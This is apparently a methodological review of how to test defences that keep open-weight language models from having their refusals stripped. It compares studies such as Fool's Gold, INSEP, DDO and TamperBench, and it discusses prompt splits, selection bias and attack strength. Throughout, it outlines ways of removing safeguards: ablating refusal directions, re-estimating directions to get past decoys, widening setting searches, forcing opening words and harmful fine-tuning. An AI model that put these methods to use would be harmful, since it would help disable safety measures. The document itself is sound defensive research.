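| Stratum | What it tests | Fatal-flaw rate, attacked defended Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prompts | Memory: whether the training took hold at all | 0.939 |
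| Paraphrases of trained prompts | Wording: whether the effect survives rephrasing | 0.841 |
| Never-trained prompts | Generalisation to new requests of the same kind | 0.899 |
| Outside benchmarks | Other authors, other selection rules, other harms | 0.41 on other kinds of harmful task |
| Benign prompts | Side effects on ordinary use | Measured by refusals and lost ability instead |

A high rate on trained prompts is the least informative result, since a model could achieve it by memorising false answers to a few hundred questions. A low rate would still be worth knowing about, because it would mean that the training had failed and there was little point in testing generalisation.

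The paraphrase group contains 248 reworded prompts, each sampled four times. Russinovich describes its rate as lying between those of the other two groups, but 0.841 is lower than both. If the defence depended on remembering prompts, the rate should be highest on trained prompts, lower on paraphrases and lowest on prompts the model had never seen in any form. The rates don't follow that order, which supports his conclusion that the defence responds to what a request is about rather than remembered phrasing.

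The cause of the dip is not established. Rewording may have made some requests less plainly hazardous. Before any attack, the defended model refused 94.4 percent of the paraphrases, compared with 100 percent of Russinovich's standard harmful prompts. The dip matters little after subtracting the score of the original, undefended model, which was 0.156 on the paraphrases after the attack. The difference between the two models is then 0.685 on the paraphrases, compared with 0.713 on never-trained prompts. Russinovich ran the paraphrase test on this model only.

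An average can also hide prompts on which a defence does nothing. Of the 74 never-trained prompts, 54 drew fatally flawed answers on all four attempts, 17 on some of them and 3 on none. Three is few, but an attacker who needed one of those three procedures would have received an answer without a fatal flaw on every attempt. Russinovich consulted these 74 prompts repeatedly while choosing among versions of the defence, so they are not his final test. On a frozen split of 50 further prompts, the rate of fatally flawed answers was 0.926.

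The benign group should include harmless prompts that look dangerous, because a defence is most likely to affect those by mistake. Brugere and colleagues measure over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections built for this purpose. Young used 350 benign prompts, 250 of them from the safe part of XSTest, and found that none matched any of the 31,323 prompts in the attack's harmless collection. For a defence that falsifies laboratory procedures, the most similar harmless prompts are about ordinary laboratory protocols, so Russinovich adds 1,200 questions from BioProBench, a benchmark on biological protocols, to his more general benign prompts.

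### Prompts from other sources and about other harms

Prompts held out of training but drawn from the same pool resemble the trained ones, because they come from the same benchmarks and passed the same filters. Prompts from an outside benchmark avoid this similarity. Russinovich kept two such benchmarks out of training entirely: AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, and FORTRESS, whose scoring rubrics turn out not to detect false answers.

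He took 50 prompts about indiscriminate weapons from AILuminate and sampled two answers to each from six of his eight models. After being attacked, the defended models gave fatally flawed answers at rates from 0.25 to 0.72, compared with 0.02 to 0.20 for the originals. The defended models did better in every case, but their rates were lower than the 0.51 to 0.90 that the seven successful models reached on his own prompts that were never used in training.

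Some of that drop is expected, because these prompts had not gone through the refusal screen or the check that the attacked original can answer, and some fall outside what the defence is meant to cover. Russinovich therefore also reports a corrected score, which he registered beforehand and computed the same way for attacked originals. On the five models where he could make that comparison, the defence added between 0.11 and 0.84. These figures are imprecise because only 12 to 30 prompts per model counted as within scope, and the correction deserves extra caution because it raises the score. The uncorrected rates are therefore safer evidence that the defence works on prompts outside its own pool.

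The clearest case is gemma-4-31B, where the attacked original made fatal errors at a rate of only 0.02. Russinovich sorted the prompts on which the defended version went wrong. He judged 17 to be inside the range of the training pool, 11 to be outside it, and another 13 to offer an attacker no real help.

He also tried 200 AILuminate prompts of the kinds that ask for a task to be done, covering harms other than chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His work on the defence focuses on chemical and biological hazards, although at least one training prompt was about explosives. On Qwen3-14B, the attacked defended model gave fatally flawed answers at a rate of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the attacked original. On the corrected score, the figures were 0.84 and 0.21. Of the 105 prompts that drew flawed answers, 66 were outside the training pool. The model seems to have learned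 something closer to a general tendency to get hazardous procedures wrong than a list of false facts about particular chemicals. However, this is one model, and a tendency that spreads to other harmful procedures might also spread to harmless ones, which makes the benign protocols more important.

Results on StrongREJECT and HarmBench are weaker evidence of generalisation, because Russinovich may have trained the defence on some of their prompts. He treats both as external benchmarks and runs them in full, but he also drew on them for his prompt pool.

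### Keeping three sets of prompts apart

In an evaluation, the defender trains the model on one set of prompts, the attacker uses another to build the attack, and the scorer uses a third to measure the result. Overlap between any two sets distorts the result, and the kind of distortion depends on which two overlap.

| Sets that overlap | Likely distortion |
|---|---|
| Defender's and scorer's | The defence looks better than it would on new requests |
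| Attacker's and scorer's | The attack looks stronger than it would on new requests |
| Defender's and attacker's | The defence looks better than it would against an attacker with other prompts |

Evaluators usually guard against overlap between training and scoring prompts. Young's 44 matches are instead between the attacker's prompts and the scoring prompts. An attack tuned on a prompt may work unusually well on that prompt. This can happen with both the original and the defended model, so subtracting the undefended floor removes some of the error, but not necessarily all of it.

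Young's data also suggest that scoring an attack on the prompts used to develop it can mislead a tester. For one attack, the change in refusal between the older and newer model had opposite signs on the development and held-out prompts in three of four model families. The prompts may not fully explain this, because Young counted refusals by keyword on the development set and with a judge on the held-out set. Even so, a tester who relied on the development figures would have reached the wrong conclusion about most of the families.

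Before training, Russinovich divides his prompts into separate splits for estimating the refusal direction, development, training and validation, and keeps some in reserve. He also tests an attack that fine-tunes the model on another stripped model's answers to 100 prompts. He compares those prompts with his training and evaluation prompts and excludes near-duplicates, because the attack might otherwise train the model on answers to the evaluation prompts.

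The separation in the INSEP evaluation is less complete. Brugere and colleagues score harm on CatQA, a collection of harmful questions sorted by category. An automatic check confirms that it shares no prompts with the training pools or with the prompts used to estimate the refusal direction for the attacks. But most of their weight-editing attacks also choose which layer to edit by testing candidates on 40 prompts from the harm evaluation set, so those 40 are not strictly held out. The resulting error should mostly make the defence look weaker, because the attacks are tuned on part of the test set.

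The overlap between the defender's and attacker's prompt sources is more serious, because it favours INSEP. INSEP's training reduces the difference between the model's activations on harmful prompts from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench and its activations on harmless prompts from Alpaca. The attacks estimate the refusal direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts drawn from the same four sources. A defence that hides the refusal direction only on prompts from these sources might fail against an attacker who uses others.

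Brugere and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B by giving the attacker a corpus that shared no prompts with the defender's training pool. They first measured how well the attacker's estimated direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

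| Model and attacker's prompts | AUC along the estimated direction | Harm score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original, overlapping prompts | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Defended, overlapping prompts | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Original, disjoint prompts | not given | 0.489 |
| Defended, disjoint prompts | 0.65 | 0.033 |

The new prompts helped the attacker find a signal, raising AUC from chance to 0.65, but the signal was too weak to use. Harm stayed at 0.033, against 0.489 for the undefended model. On this evidence, the overlap did not produce INSEP's good result. But the test used Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two smallest of the eight models evaluated, and partially recovering the signal might matter more in a larger model. The disjoint prompts also came from CatQA, the usual source of the scoring prompts, so anyone repeating the test should first divide CatQA between attacker and scorer.

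The paper makes the result conditional on training prompts diverse enough to cover what an attacker might choose. Adding more prompts does not guarantee that coverage. In trials on the same small model, the best version trained on a corpus of 50,050 harmful prompts scored 0.677 on a combined measure of safety, helpfulness and general knowledge, while the best version trained on the paper's extended pool of 5,056 prompts scored 0.700.

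CatQA is also one of the eight sources of Russinovich's prompts. Using CatQA to compare INSEP with Fool's Gold would test INSEP on new questions but Fool's Gold partly on questions it may have been trained on. No public benchmark is held out for every defence, so a fair comparison has to start by either checking the candidate test prompts against each defence's training data or writing new prompts that none of the developers has seen.

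## Freezing the test split and scoring it once

Held-out prompts stop being a fair test of a defence once someone uses results on them to make a choice. If a developer trains eight versions of a defence and picks the one that scores best on held-out prompts, that score depends partly on how good the version is and partly on luck with those particular prompts. The luck won't carry over to an attacker's requests, so the winning score is too high on average.

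Fool's Gold involves this kind of choice. In the second stage of training, Russinovich measures the fatal-flaw rate on the validation split after each round. He continues for up to eight rounds, as long as the rate keeps rising by more than 0.01 and the attacked model still gives at least 100 answers to train against that have no fatal flaw. He keeps every version and picks the one with the highest validation rate among those that pass the check on benign requests. He never trains on the validation prompts, but he uses their results to decide when to stop training and which version he would release.

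Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much a selected result can shrink on new data. They looked for properties of test questions that predict a language model's errors. On one benchmark, the one property that stood out among 34 candidates was associated with a 36-point difference in error rates, but the difference was 5 points on questions they had set aside. They caution that this drop doesn't show that the true difference is zero.

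The same thing happens when people rank whole models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split the tasks of public AI benchmarks in half, ranked models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. Sets of hazardous prompts are often much smaller than those benchmarks, so luck can affect their results more.

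### How large the error can be

Suppose a developer has eight versions of a defence, all with a true fatal-flaw rate of 0.5, and scores one answer from each version to each of 74 prompts. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 74) ≈ 0.058

If the eight errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest lies on average 1.42 standard errors above zero. The best-looking version would therefore score about 0.58, although it is no better than the others:

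1.42 × 0.058 ≈ 0.08

An error of that size can change a verdict. By the same calculation, if eight versions each had a true rate of 0.35, the best would score about 0.43, above Russinovich's threshold of 0.40.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the versions answer the same prompts. A prompt on which every version is likely to make a fatal error raises all eight scores together, so only luck specific to one version can affect the choice. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses a model of scores which implies that the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the versions' scores. In a family of five closely related models, Yang and Chen estimated ρ at 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample, and at 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the two benchmarks.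 With those values, the inflation of 0.08 falls to about 0.06 or 0.02. The models were answering harmless questions in mathematics and general knowledge, so these figures are only a rough guide for versions of a defence.

The inflation in Fool's Gold is probably at the lower end for two other reasons. Russinovich samples four answers to each prompt, which averages out some of the luck. His versions also come from successive rounds of training and are unlikely to be equally good, so a later version can score highest because it is better.

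However, the calculation applies only when a developer chooses from a finished list of versions. Many developers also look at what went wrong, change the training and test again on the same prompts. Yang and Chen's guarantees don't cover versions built from such feedback, and there is no comparably simple formula for the resulting error.

A developer could try to correct the winning score instead of collecting new prompts. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by drawing many random samples from the tasks and re-ranking the models on each. This cut the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points, but the method assumes a fixed pool of models. Using more prompts also reduces the inflation, but slowly. By their rule for sizing a benchmark, keeping the expected inflation below 0.02 in the example above would take about 1,270 prompts if the errors were independent. A separate test split of 74 prompts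 would have the same random error as the validation split but no selection bias, if nobody had used it to choose anything.

### The procedure

1. Assign every prompt to a split before training, and fill the test split first.
2. Record a hash of each split file and deposit the hashes with a third party.
3. Choose the version of the defence using only the validation split.
4. Fix the attack procedure, the judge, the pass marks and the rules for excluding answers.
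5. Score the test split once, for both the attacked defended model and the attacked original.
6. Publish the validation and test figures side by side.

The tester can compute the attack's edit only from the final defended weights, so fixing the attack in advance means choosing how to search for the edit and which prompts to use in the search. Russinovich sets aside development prompts for checking that each attack works.

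The judge needs to be frozen because even an unchanged judge is not perfectly consistent. In one of Russinovich's checks, resubmitting the same borderline material to the judge changed 10.6 percent of the labels. A developer who reran the judge and kept the more favourable score would again be selecting on luck, without changing the model. Russinovich names a dated version of his judge so that a silent update by its provider can't change how it scores between validation and test.

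The attacked original belongs in the fifth step because selection distorts the comparison between the defended model and this undefended floor. The developer picks the defended model, but not the attacked original, for its high fatal-flaw rate. Any inflation from that selection therefore adds to the difference between their rates, which is the measure of the defence's effect.

The rule about scoring once is hardest to keep when the result is disappointing. A developer who resumes training after a bad test score has turned the test split into a second validation split. The next version then needs new test prompts, so it helps to keep some in reserve from the beginning.

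### What happened on confirmatory prompts

Russinovich reports a second fatal-flaw rate for each of his eight models, measured on confirmatory prompts he did not use to choose the version. Both rates in the table are for the defended model after the attack.

| Model | Validation rate | Confirmatory rate | Confirmatory prompts | Change | Source of confirmatory prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.202 | 0.225 | 61 | +0.023 | Frozen split |
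| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.508 | 0.515 | 65 | +0.007 | Frozen split |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.654 | 0.700 | 30 | +0.046 | Frozen split |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 50 | +0.027 | Frozen split |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.617 | 0.579 | 70 | −0.038 | Frozen split |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.726 | 0.632 | 100 | −0.094 | Untouched prompts |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.857 | 0.787 | 100 | −0.070 | Untouched prompts |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.511 | 0.523 | 100 | +0.012 | Fresh set |

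Each model's validation and confirmatory rates are on the same side of the 0.40 mark. If choosing versions had badly inflated the validation rates, most of the confirmatory rates should be lower, but five of the eight are higher. The average change is −0.011. This is good evidence against a large selection effect, but it can't rule out a small one, because with 30 to 100 prompts, chance alone can easily move a rate by several hundredths.

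A frozen test split is the standard design. Russinovich set the test prompts aside before training and scored them once, after choosing the version. He reports that the rates on this split stay within 0.05 of the validation rates, which is true of all five models with a usable frozen split. His claim does not cover gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-31B, whose rates fell by more than 0.05 on other prompts.

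Russinovich rebuilds the refusal screen and the splits for every model, and a strict screen can leave few prompts to divide among the splits. The frozen test split was empty for gpt-oss-20b and held only four prompts for gemma-4-31B, where each prompt would have counted for a quarter of the result. For these two models he used 100 prompts that he had never assigned to any split. This is a reasonable fix, and in one respect these prompts are cleaner than the frozen split. But a developer who fills the test split first won't need to find a replacement later, when there is more freedom to choose a convenient one.

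These two models also show the largest falls. The untouched prompts do not seem to have been easier to answer correctly. The attacked original of gpt-oss-20b had a fatal-flaw rate of about 0.50 on them, compared with 0.45 on the validation prompts, and gemma-4-31B's floor also rose slightly. Selection and chance are therefore likelier explanations. Chance alone could explain the falls, since both confirmatory rates lie inside the 95 percent intervals around the validation rates. The drop still matters for gpt-oss-20b, because the defence's own contribution fell by half. For gemma-4-31B, that contribution fell by only a tenth, to 0.755.

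Russinovich also applied the training recipe to Qwen3.8-27B, which was released after he had fixed both the recipe and the test set, so he could not have adjusted the recipe to suit it. He scored the finished model on a fresh set of 100 prompts. A frozen split guards against choosing a version of one model that scored well by luck. Testing on a model released later also guards against a recipe that happens to suit the models used to develop it. The rate held up, at 0.523 against 0.511. But Qwen3.8-27B is a successor to the Qwen3.5 family, three of whose members were already in the study, so the result is weaker evidence about unrelated models.

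### How results leak into development

Russinovich discloses that he included the frozen test prompts in the totals from which he calculated some pass marks during development, although he did not inspect results on individual test prompts. A version that happened to do well on the frozen prompts would therefore have been slightly more likely to pass, which biases the confirmatory rate in favour of the defence.

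The size of this leak depends on what share of each total came from the frozen prompts. For example, 50 frozen prompts pooled with 74 validation prompts would make up 40 percent of the total. Of the three confirmatory sets without this weakness, the rate fell on the two untouched sets and rose slightly on the fresh one. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the test prompts in a separate file that the development code never loads.

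A leak on the attacker's side usually makes the defence look weaker. Brugere and colleagues, for example, chose which layer to edit using the same 40 prompts they used for scoring. They rated each candidate layer by the share of those prompts that the model still refused plus a penalty for disturbing its output on benign prompts, and kept the layer with the lowest total. A defence that passes despite such a leak has passed a slightly harder test. The leak matters most when a tester concludes that somebody else's defence doesn't work, because a defence that narrowly fails might have passed a fair test.

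Young avoided this by freezing the held-out set before generating any responses to it. Each attack search tried 100 settings on a separate set of 100 development prompts. Across the 42 edited models in the main comparison, refusal counts on the development prompts had a rank correlation of 0.77 with refusal on the held-out prompts. The development prompts were therefore useful for choosing an attack, but they were sometimes misleading about whether a newer model's refusals were harder to remove than an older one's.

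Test information may also have leaked into the design of INSEP, which would favour the defence. Brugere and colleagues chose its training data based on trials on Llama-3.2-1B, partly by the harm scores under their suite of attacks. The final evaluation includes the same model and attacks. The effect is probably small, because the best of the eight combinations they tried scored only 0.019 above the average.

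A more serious imbalance would arise if a developer tuned one defence and ran its rivals at their published settings. Brugere and colleagues used default settings for every method in their main comparison, but they had developed INSEP's defaults themselves, with this kind of evaluation in view. They then trained 100 versions of each of five methods, including INSEP, to search for better settings. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best version of any rival scored 0.763 on their combined measure of safety and usefulness, while INSEP scored 0.864 with its defaults. The rival scored lower even though picking the best of 100 versions inflates its score, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain INSEP's lead on this model.

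A developer who freezes the prompts and scores the test split once can still try several ways of excluding answers, grouping prompts or calculating the result. Young did not preregister the study and added analyses after the held-out results were known, some in response to reviewers. The paper labels all of these added analyses exploratory.

Late analyses tend to favour whatever conclusion the analyst wants, which for a developer is usually that the defence works. Several of Young's late analyses instead weakened the apparent findings. One added an estimate of how much results vary between attack runs. Only one of the unadjusted differences between an older and a newer model, in the OLMo family, was then clearly distinguishable from zero under both of the ways Young modelled that variation. This makes wishful analysis less plausible here, but the label is still right because readers can't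 know which other analyses Young would have added if the results had come out differently.

### Public test sets age

A test split that one developer has scored only once may still be overused by the field as a whole. Once the prompts are public, other developers can train on them, as Fool's Gold and INSEP both did with prompts from public safety benchmarks. Even if nobody trains on them, researchers who keep publishing whichever defence scores best on the same prompts are collectively selecting for luck, just as one developer does when choosing among eight versions.

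Readers seldom know how many versions were tested to produce a published score. Yang and Chen cite a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public ranking platform before a single release, then released the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates this practice on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. In the simulation, privately testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

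There is little direct evidence on how fast sets of hazardous prompts age, but work on image recognition gives some reason for optimism about reusing them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that models tested on ImageNet, a large image collection, make much more similar mistakes than independent models would, and shows that this similarity makes reusing the test set less harmful than the usual theory predicts. This is because, as in the worked example, luck shared by all the models doesn't affect which one scores best. However, similarity does not protect against a developer who trains on the test prompts.

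*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a way to reuse held-out data safely in situations where the only safe approach known until then was to collect a fresh set each time. The method limits how much the analyst learns about the held-out data from each query, which is hard to do usefully with only 50 to 100 prompts. For sets of that size, collecting new prompts is more practical.

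New prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the old prompts had become familiar. Testers should also run the attacked original model on both sets. If its score stays about the same while the attacked defended model's score falls, part of the defended model's earlier score probably came from familiar prompts.

The new prompts stay useful for longer if they are kept private, but the result is then harder to check. Outsiders can't see whether the prompts are sensible, whether some duplicate training prompts or whether the judge labelled the answers correctly. Checking is even harder when the material is hazardous, because researchers have good reasons to withhold the answers too. Russinovich publishes code, hashed lists of the splits and the numerical verdicts, so others can recalculate his statistics. He withholds the false answers used in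 training, the text produced by attacked models, and the attacked and defended models themselves. He acknowledges that others can't reproduce the training runs or the judgements of content from the public code alone. Brugere and colleagues also release no defended or attacked models.

One workable compromise is to report results on both a public set, which anyone can rerun, and a private set held by an independent evaluator. The evaluator would publish the private prompts when retiring them, unless they are too hazardous to release. It would also have to publish every result and limit how many versions each developer may submit. Xu and colleagues point out that picking the best score inflates results even on private benchmarks, because the inflation comes from sampling noise and doesn't require anyone to have seen the questions.

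## Making sure the attack is strong enough to count

A frozen test split keeps a developer from benefiting from a lucky choice of version, but the score can still be misleading if the attack was weak. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B against a deliberately weakened fine-tuning attack, with few training steps and very little harmful data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the defended model's harm score was 0.07 under that attack and at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack.

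A tester who ran only the weakened attack would have reported that the defence worked. Testers therefore need to check that the attack is strong enough before they score the defence.

### Attack acceptance

Russinovich calls this check attack acceptance. After attacking a defended model, he looks at the fatal-flaw rate only if the attack meets four conditions:

- The attacked model refuses at most 0.2 of the hazardous prompts reserved for this check.
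- At most 0.25 of its output is degenerate, on hazardous and on harmless prompts.
- A judge finds that the model really complies with hazardous requests and doesn't give evasive or sanitised answers.
- If the model can either reason at length before answering or answer at once, the attack meets the other conditions in both of these thinking modes.

Each condition rules out a way of mistaking a failed attack for a good defence. If the model still refuses half the time, that shows only that the edit failed to remove the refusals. If the edit has wrecked the model, its wrong answers come from the damage, not the defence. An edit can also stop a model from refusing without getting it to help, and counting refusals wouldn't reveal this. Thinking mode matters because it measurably changes how well attacks work, and anyone running the model on their own machine can force it on or off.

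If an attack fails a condition, Russinovich gives the defence no credit and searches for a stronger attack. He uses the strongest attack he can find that meets the conditions, whether it comes from a research paper or from hobbyists who publish models stripped of their safety defences.

GPT-OSS-20B shows why an attack's source shouldn't matter. As described earlier, single-direction edits barely worked on this model, so a tester who tried only those could have credited almost any defence with protecting it. But Russinovich found an attack on it that met his conditions, as he did for the other seven models.

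Failed attacks also distort comparisons between models. In Young's comparison of the two Gemma models, for example, leaving out the one attack that failed outright on the newer model reversed the overall result.

Choosing the strongest attack for each model means that the accepted attack can differ from one model to the next, so a difference between two models' fatal-flaw rates may partly reflect the attacks. Russinovich gives this as one reason not to read his results for the three Qwen3.5 models as a trend with size. The choice made little difference on Qwen3-14B, where all five variants of the attack he tried met the conditions and gave fatal-flaw rates between 0.91 and 0.96.

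These conditions suit a defence that allows refusal to be removed but tries to degrade the answers. A defence that tries to preserve refusal could never pass a test that used them, because the tester would reject every attack the defence withstood as too weak. For such a defence, the tester can require the attack to meet the conditions on the undefended original, then put at least as much effort into attacking the defended model and count the remaining refusals. This is only a minimum, since an attack strong enough for the original may be too weak for the defended model.

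### Deriving the attack from the defended model

An attack computed on the original can fail on the defended model, as noted earlier, simply because the defence has turned the refusal direction. If c is the cosine similarity between the old direction and the new one, suppressing the old one leaves this share of the signal along the new one:

√(1 − c²)

With c = 0.5, about 87 percent of the signal remains. The defended model would keep refusing, but only because the tester attacked the wrong place.

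*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) introduces DDO, a defence that edits a finished model without retraining it, and compares it with 14 other edits of that kind. Three of the alternatives changed the model's internal geometry in simple, linear ways. When the attacker re-estimated the direction on the defended model, the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts the model complied with) was between 68 and 92 percent, compared with 85 percent for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the paper's main test model.

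DDO is built to withstand a fresh estimate. It adds a strong decoy signal that appears mainly on harmful prompts, so the attacker's estimate picks up this signal and the edit removes the decoy instead of refusal. An attack using a single fresh estimate had a 1.8 percent success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

An attacker who finds that the model still refuses can estimate again. When Muhamed and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds, the attack's success rate reached 65 percent, even though they tested a version of DDO with more varied decoys. Three defences that rely on training did no better overall. The attack's success rates against them were between 1 and 5 percent after a single estimate and between 58 and 75 percent at their highest over the eight rounds.

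Some of that success came with a drop in conversation quality. By the eighth round, the model defended with DDO scored 5.82 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the undefended model before any attack. Another defended model, trained with a method called ReFAT, fell to 4.01. A tester should therefore check every round for degenerate output, not just the last.

Like Fool's Gold, DDO assumes that the attacker can't get the original model. That is reasonable for a developer publishing a new model, but not for a hosting platform that adds the defence to a model people have already downloaded.

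### Why one attack is not enough

Even a freshly derived attack tests only one way of removing refusal. Brugere and colleagues found that earlier studies of abliteration defences had each used at most one attack from the abliteration family. They tested seven defences, including their own, INSEP, against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth forces the opening words of the model's answer.

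The table gives mean harm scores across the eight models for the undefended originals and for three of the defences. LAT, or latent adversarial training, trains a model to stay safe while its activations are disturbed. ART trains the model against a simulated abliteration.

| Attack | Undefended | LAT | ART | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one direction | 0.455 | 0.436 | 0.368 | 0.080 |
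| Removing one direction, with an offset | 0.462 | 0.043 | 0.386 | 0.104 |
| Removing several directions | 0.418 | 0.139 | 0.351 | 0.113 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.820 | 0.506 | 0.371 | 0.081 |
| Forcing the opening words | 0.339 | 0.003 | 0.286 | 0.036 |

A tester who used only the edit with an offset would have judged LAT close to perfect, with an average score of 0.043. Under the automated search, the same models averaged 0.506. These averages make LAT look better than it is, because on Llama-3.2-1B it produced a model that also refused most harmless requests and scored about 0.003 under every attack. Excluding that model raises the averages to 0.049 and 0.578.

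Muhamed and colleagues saw the same pattern on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing one direction succeeded on 6.8 percent of prompts against LAT and 4.4 percent against ReFAT. An automated search succeeded on 82.3 percent against LAT and 85.3 percent against ReFAT, close to the 88.7 percent it achieved with no defence.

Testers can't find the strongest attack once and then use only that, because which attack is strongest can depend on the defence. In Brugere and colleagues' grid, the automated search did the most harm on all eight undefended models but was one of the weaker attacks on INSEP, where removing several directions did the most harm on four of the eight models. Brugere and colleagues explain that the automated search builds on the estimated refusal direction, which INSEP blurs, whereas the attack on several directions finds its targets in another way.

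Results on one model don't reliably show which attack to use on the next. For ART and another defence, AMRA, the ranking of the five attacks varied so much between models that Brugere and colleagues could not distinguish it from chance.

Their grid is the widest so far for abliteration, but none of its five attacks corresponds to the repeated estimates that got past DDO and the three trained defences. INSEP's low scores therefore don't show how it would do against repeated estimates.

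### How widely to search

Every attack has settings, and an attacker can try as many as time allows. Brugere and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B by searching a wider range of settings for three of their weight edits. The table shows the harm score of the strongest of the three. Representation rerouting (RR) is a defence that diverts the activations leading to harmful output.

| Version of Llama-3.2-1B | Standard search | Wider search |
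|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.328 |
| ART | 0.049 | 0.538 |
| RR | 0.135 | 0.776 |

The wider search made almost no difference to the undefended model, but it more than doubled INSEP's worst-case harm and raised RR's nearly to the undefended model's level. A tester who had adjusted the search on the undefended model would have concluded that the standard range was wide enough. ART looked safer than INSEP under the standard search but considerably less safe under the wider one. INSEP's two figures come from different numbers of training runs, so the exact size of its increase is uncertain.

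Training INSEP against the wider search reduced its worst-case harm to 0.133, which shows that the weakness could be fixed, but only after someone had looked for it.

The search for a stronger attack has no natural stopping point, but a useful check is to plot the attack's success against the effort spent and confirm that doubling the effort no longer increases it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) takes this check from earlier research on attacks against machine-learning systems and applies it to fine-tuning by letting the attack run for longer. In all 72 runs, which covered six defences on four models at three learning rates, the defended model ended up more harmful than at release. An attacker can decide how much effort to spend after the developer has chosen a defence and published the model.

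Testers can strengthen an attack in several ways, and success may level off with one but not with another. Muhamed and colleagues gave their attacker between 32 and 1,024 prompts of each kind for estimating the direction, and the success rate against DDO stayed between 6 and 12 percent. When they let the attacker remove 16 directions instead of one, the rate against the basic version rose from 4 to 39 percent. A tester who had increased only the number of prompts would have seen little change and stopped too soon. Testers should therefore report which kinds of effort they increased, how far, and whether success was still rising at the end.

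### Mean harm and worst-case harm

A tester who runs several attacks needs a way to combine the results. Brugere and colleagues report both the mean and the maximum harm. The mean indicates how much of the range of attacks a defence covers, while the maximum measures what an attacker gets by trying every attack and keeping the best.

Their results on Qwen2.5-7B show how far apart the answers can be:

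| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Mean harm over five attacks | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.504 | 0.847 |
| LAT | 0.355 | 0.862 |
| ART | 0.351 | 0.598 |
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.171 |

LAT and ART both clearly reduce mean harm, and by the same amount. But LAT gives no protection in the worst case, because an attacker who chooses the automated search does slightly better against it than against the undefended model.

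The worst case is the better guide for deciding whether to publish a model. An attacker can try all five attacks in private, at no risk, and needs only one to work. Once that person uploads the modified model, others can use it without repeating the search.

The mean also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Forcing the model's opening words is the only one of the five attacks that doesn't edit the weights. Without it, LAT's mean harm on this model rises to 0.443 and ART's only to 0.363, so the two defences no longer appear tied. A developer could lower the mean by adding attacks that the defence already stops, but adding attacks can never lower the maximum.

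The mean is still useful. A defence with a low mean and a high maximum has a specific weakness that its developer may be able to repair. A high mean suggests that the whole approach is failing.

The highest of several measured attack scores is partly high by luck, just as the best score among several versions of a defence is. This luck makes the defence look weaker, so it matters most when a tester wants to show that somebody else's defence doesn't work. As with choosing among defences, the remedy is to use development prompts to choose the strongest attack, then score it on the frozen split.

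### Further training

DDO, INSEP and Fool's Gold are mainly defences against weight edits, and their developers treat harmful fine-tuning as a different problem. Brugere and colleagues tested fine-tuning in one comparison, on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.727. The seven defended models scored between 0.705 and 0.790, with four of them scoring worse than the undefended model. INSEP scored 0.717, compared with 0.146 under the strongest weight edit.

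TamperBench, the framework built by Hossain and colleagues, covers attacks that INSEP's grid leaves out. It has nine attacks, none of which is an abliteration. Eight train the model further, and one disturbs its internal representations while it runs. The team applied the framework to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10 percent. This limit serves the same purpose as Russinovich's condition on degenerate output. Without it, the search sometimes selected models that seemed very harmful but were no longer capable of much. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 59 to 18 percent.

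All 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. Training a model to give in to a particular kind of jailbreak was the most harmful attack on 14 of them and averaged 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning was close behind at 0.81 to 0.82. Of the five defended versions, the one trained with TAR reduced worst-case harm the most, by 0.12. However, that version's general knowledge score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

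Larger models were no more resistant to attack in preliminary tests. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

Given these results, a developer who leaves fine-tuning out of the tests needs a good reason. Muhamed and colleagues argue that most people who strip the safety defences from open-weight models use public, automated tools that need no training, so a defence against those tools addresses the most common threat. This is a sound reason for studying weight edits, provided the developer claims protection only against those tools.

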